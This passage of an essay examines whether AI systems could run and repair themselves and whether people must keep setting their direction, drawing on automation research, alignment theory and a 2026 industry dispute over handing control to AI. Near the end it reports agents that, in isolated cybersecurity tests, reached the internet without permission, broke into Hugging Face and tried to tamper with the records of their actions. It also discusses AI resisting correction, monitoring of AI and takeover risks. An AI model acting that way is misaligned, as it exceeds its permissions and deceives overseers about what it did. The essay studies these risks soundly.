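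Watching for faults is hard too. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. Alarms can monitor for faults instead, but someone has to notice if an alarm stops working. A control system may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

Her remedies include regular practice at manual control, simulator training, and automatic systems that fail obviously. She concludes that the most successful systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to act. A company that automates 99 per cent of its repairs and then cuts its training budget may be badly prepared for the rest.

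Bainbridge expected people to keep a large part in automated systems, mainly because some automation isn't worth its cost and the public won't accept dangerous systems run without people. She thought failures lasting only seconds needed an automatic response, since no person could react in time. Her argument is therefore strong against partial automation, but it doesn't show that a machine could never handle the cases left to people. A machine that could handle them wouldn't need a skilled operator as a backup.

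### Ashby, Lehman and the missing test plan

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, which describes how many responses a machine would need to handle every case. Suppose a system faces 12 kinds of disturbance and its controller has 3 possible responses. If each response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, the controller can't reduce the number of outcomes below 12/3, or 4. To get the same good outcome every time, it needs at least 12 responses.

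One response, such as restarting a program, often deals with many faults, so a controller can manage with far fewer responses than there are faults. But it needs at least one that works for each fault. The Enactors could apply a plan, try again or delete old plans. None of these helped once the plan in use had disappeared, but the engineers could edit the records directly. Ashby's law doesn't require the extra responses to come from people. An AI agent that can write new programs has far more responses than an Enactor, but also more ways to do damage.

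The list of possible faults doesn't stay fixed either. From the 1970s, the computer scientist Meir Lehman studied how large programs such as IBM's OS/360 operating system changed, and summarised his findings in several laws. The first is that a program people use in the real world must keep changing or become less and less satisfactory, because the world around it changes. The second is that these changes make the program more complex unless someone works to prevent that. Lehman based the laws on a limited number of systems, so they are closer to rules of thumb than to laws of physics.

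A self-managing system would have to keep modifying itself to remain useful, and some of its changes would introduce new faults. If each repair creates an average of q new faults, and each of those needs its own repair, then one original fault leads to an average of 1/(1 − q) repairs. That is 1.25 repairs when q is 0.2, 10 when q is 0.9 and 100 when q is 0.99. If q reaches 1, repairs create faults as fast as they remove them.

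The software tester James Bach made such a prediction about the singularity in *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It* (2007). He argues that more complex technology breaks down more easily, and that the resources needed to overcome this "complexity barrier" will approach infinity. In the calculation above, this would happen if growing complexity pushed q towards 1, but Bach gives no evidence that it must. Better tests and simpler designs can reduce q, and cloud systems have become far more complex since 2007 without becoming unusable.

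He also argues that a program that could take over from humanity would need an even more masterful program to debug it, which would need another, and so on without end. This assumes that a checker must be more sophisticated than what it checks. Lean's small kernel is a counterexample, since it can check proofs far longer than anyone could read.

Bach's best objection is that he has never seen "a workable test plan for the Singularity". A tester has to know what the system should do, which conditions to try and what would count as a failure. Kephart and Chess conceded that it would be "virtually impossible" to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones. They suggested running new components alongside trusted ones instead, but this reveals only the problems that arise during the trial. After its outage, AWS said it was building extra tests of how the program that had overloaded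 itself recovers. Incident-Arena and SRE-Marathon are partial test plans for self-healing, which today's agents don't pass reliably, and nobody has a comparable test for a system that redesigns itself for decades.

### Comparing failure rates

People also cause outages. On 1 September 2026, an engineer servicing equipment disconnected part of Google's cloud in the central United States for about four hours, according to ServerNews' *RTFM-ошибка гиперскейл-уровня* (2026). In February 2017, an AWS engineer mistyped a command and took far more storage servers offline than intended, which disrupted websites across the United States. A list of automation failures therefore doesn't show that people would do better. To show that, one would have to compare the failure rates of people and machines doing the same work.

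The public record doesn't provide those rates. AWS lists 18 major events between April 2011 and October 2025, or about one every ten months. The list leaves out faults that automation repaired or engineers caught in time. AWS also grew a great deal over those years, so a steady number of major events could mean that its systems became much more reliable for their size.

Even if the rates were known, they could justify automation but not the removal of people. Suppose a company has 100 faults a year, and its engineers take an hour to fix each one, or 100 hours of disruption in total. It then installs software that fixes 99 of them in a minute each. The remaining fault is unusual, and the engineers, now out of practice, take 15 hours to fix it. Total disruption falls to about 17 hours, so the company is much better off, even though its worst outage is far longer. If it then dismisses the engineers,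 the remaining fault doesn't get fixed.

Complete self-management therefore depends on the share of faults that the machine can never repair by itself. DBA-Bench, a test of repairs to live databases, comes closer to measuring this share because the automated systems work without help. Fu and colleagues report that human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of its cases, and the best automated system repaired 17.9 per cent.

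## Whether people would still have to set the direction

Even if a system could do all the work and repair every fault, including the ones that defeat today's automated administrators, someone would still have to decide what the work was for. I. J. Good called such a machine people's last invention only on condition that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote him often leave this condition out. Without it, people seem to have nothing left to do once the machine ends the need for human inventors, but Good's condition means they still have to control the machine.

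In a 1959 lecture, Good said that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1962) imagined machines whose suggestions would guide people, and thought they would work as long as the suggestions were sensible and the machines came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". But an impressive box might lead people to follow the advice even if it was not sensible.

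Giving a machine the aim of serving people doesn't settle who decides what serves them, or how often. People might set the direction once and let the machine follow it, or they might have to keep correcting it. They might also have good reason to keep the decision for themselves, even if the machine would decide better.

### Settling the direction once

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should follow people's "coherent extrapolated volition" instead of their present wishes. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. In his example, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. Someone who knows it is in box B serves him better by giving him that box.

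The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that designers should specify a procedure for finding the right goals and let the AI carry it out. Any list of goals written in an earlier century would have preserved that century's moral mistakes, and a list written today would probably preserve ours. A superintelligence should be better than its designers at working out what people would endorse on reflection.

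This is an advantage over a fixed list, but the designers still have to decide whose wishes count and how to combine them. Suppose that, however long people reflected, a third of them would rank three possible futures A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever future the AI chose, two thirds of people would prefer a particular alternative. Condorcet discovered this paradox in the eighteenth century, and more knowledge removes it only if people change their rankings. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to hold back where wishes conflict, but if A is what happens when the AI does nothing, holding back has the same result as choosing A.

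In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield draw on the economics of such cases to argue that any coherent measure of social welfare requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue. A machine could carry out that judgement, but it can't arrive at it just by adding up individual wishes.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo (2026) quotes in *Handing over humanity*, writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo replies that it is unclear how anyone could establish that the AI was fully aligned. Her objection is strongest if the handover is permanent. People who are 95 per cent sure that the AI is aligned are then accepting a 5 per cent chance of losing their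 future for good, whereas if they could take control back, being wrong might mean only a few bad years.

### Instructions that run out

Even a simple contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday is incomplete, because neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the instructions people give to AI are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. People can't foresee every situation, covering even the foreseeable ones would take too much work, and some of what they care about is hard to describe or check. They may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. In that case, more detailed instructions would be worse because they would fix in advance what people had good reason to leave open.

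People's wishes also change. Suppose a machine carries out its original instructions perfectly, but each year 2 per cent of the instructions that still match what people want stop matching. After 34 years, only about half of the machine's work would be what people wanted. It would still be perfect by the original standard, but to keep serving people well it would have to accept corrections.

This doesn't mean a person has to fill every gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on the boxes, it will knock the vase over. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention the vase walks around it, because she knows other people would blame her for breaking it. No simple rule about vases could replace this knowledge. If the boxes held urgent medical equipment, most people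 would forgive a broken vase, unless the patients held the vase sacred and believed that breaking it would slow their recovery.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI to learn to predict what a community would judge wrong in each situation. A machine that did this well could fill most gaps without human input, which weakens the argument that people must stay involved. But people form such judgements partly by arguing about new cases and deciding them. If machines settled all the new cases, they would have fewer and fewer recent human judgements to learn from. They would have to predict what people would have concluded, with no real decisions to check the predictions against.

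A system that protects its present goals might still resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss one possible remedy, which is to make the AI uncertain about what people want so that it has a reason to value their corrections.

### The right to decide

Even a machine that knew exactly what people wanted might have no right to rule them. The philosopher David Estlund argues that being correct about what others should do doesn't by itself give anyone authority over them. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to take away his cigarettes.

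In a well-known theory of authority, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that someone normally has legitimate authority over people if they would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following that person's instructions than by deciding for themselves. Pilots have good reason to obey air traffic controllers, for example. By this test, a sufficiently capable AI could have authority over a great deal. But Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. The disagreement about AI is largely over whether choosing a society's future is one of those matters.

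The computer scientist Jaron Lanier takes the second view. He denies that technology develops by itself. In 2013 he argued that a society that doesn't emphasise individual agency in effect denies people "clout, dignity, and self-determination". Pope Leo XIV put more weight on responsibility when he addressed AI scientists in October 2026. According to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026), he said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure who is responsible for what they do.

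If authority rests on consent, people could presumably consent to being governed by a machine. Teslo finds it hard to see what part the consent of most of humanity would play. A worldwide vote might provide it, but people born afterwards would have had no say, so they would need a way to withdraw. Democracies already delegate decisions on these terms. A central bank sets interest rates with more expertise than most voters have, and the legislature can change its mandate. The argument from consent therefore allows people to let machines make a great many decisions, provided people can take back that power.

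These are arguments about what people should accept. They don't show that a machine with no right to govern would govern badly.

### Losing influence without choosing to

People could also lose control of their future without voting to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to run. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. If machines did the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

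Governments would need people less too. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens than those that rely on taxing them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI to have a similar effect. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government that had replaced them with obedient machines wouldn't face such refusals.

Decisions could shift from people to AI through differences in company growth, even if no AI wants power and no company that uses human review gives it up. Suppose that companies in which people review every major decision grow by 10 per cent a year, while those that leave the decisions to AI grow by 20 per cent. If the second group starts with a tenth of the market, it will have half after about 25 years.

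The obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, may backfire because people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, including tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

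People might also keep the right to decide but lose the ability to use it. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, which also requires the necessary knowledge. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research behind new AI systems, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such forecasts leave out politics and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that strengthens the trend but none that weakens it, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Some resistance has already begun. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building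 a data centre in their community.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition, and expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. A strike works only while employers need workers, so people would have to organise before machines had taken most of the jobs. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly, but no good reason to expect the opposition to win.

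### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases demonstrably better than people can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. In February Amodei had said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even where they make worse decisions than AI.

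Rival executives objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

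Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei thinks handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea" but has a mixed view of letting it complete whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. He argued that even if an autocracy could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. According to Castro, Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

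The two men's stated positions are thus very close. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei accusing some rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei about the slogans.

Observers disagree about whether Amodei's reply settles the matter. Axios relied on unnamed sources for its account of opinion inside Anthropic, though it stands by the report. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

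Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear for a car or a drug, but less clear for larger tasks. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He said the AI's judgement could derive from human values, but distributing a society's resources is a large part of governing it. Building the next AI is also hard to classify. Amodei accepts that this work may need limits, but Claude was already writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

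Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect machines to replace humans as the driving force of society. He told an audience at Harvard that people share this "silent consensus" because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his listeners to reject the consensus, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

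Mowshowitz replies that people who reject a handover still need a plan. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using AI to monitor other AI, so that people stay in control and well-behaved systems stay ahead of dangerous ones. But this would require a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. The only alternative Mowshowitz considers no worse than a handover is to not build superintelligence.

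### What the companies' rules require

AI companies have begun to write human oversight into the rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Under the update, models should serve what people value, subject to human oversight and within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the same gap in instructions.

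Microsoft puts more emphasis on obedience. In September it published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the code, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model that followed the code would sometimes score lower than one that broke it, so by Microsoft's standard the highest-scoring system isn't always the best. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

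Models don't always follow the rules published for them. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

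Even if machines obeyed people perfectly, that would not settle which people they obeyed. OpenAI sets the boundaries in its Model Spec, so a superintelligent system that followed them could remain under human control while most of humanity had no say in its direction. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks between companies, states and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else. If machines also ran the main functions of a state, someone trying to seize power would need far fewer people to cooperate.
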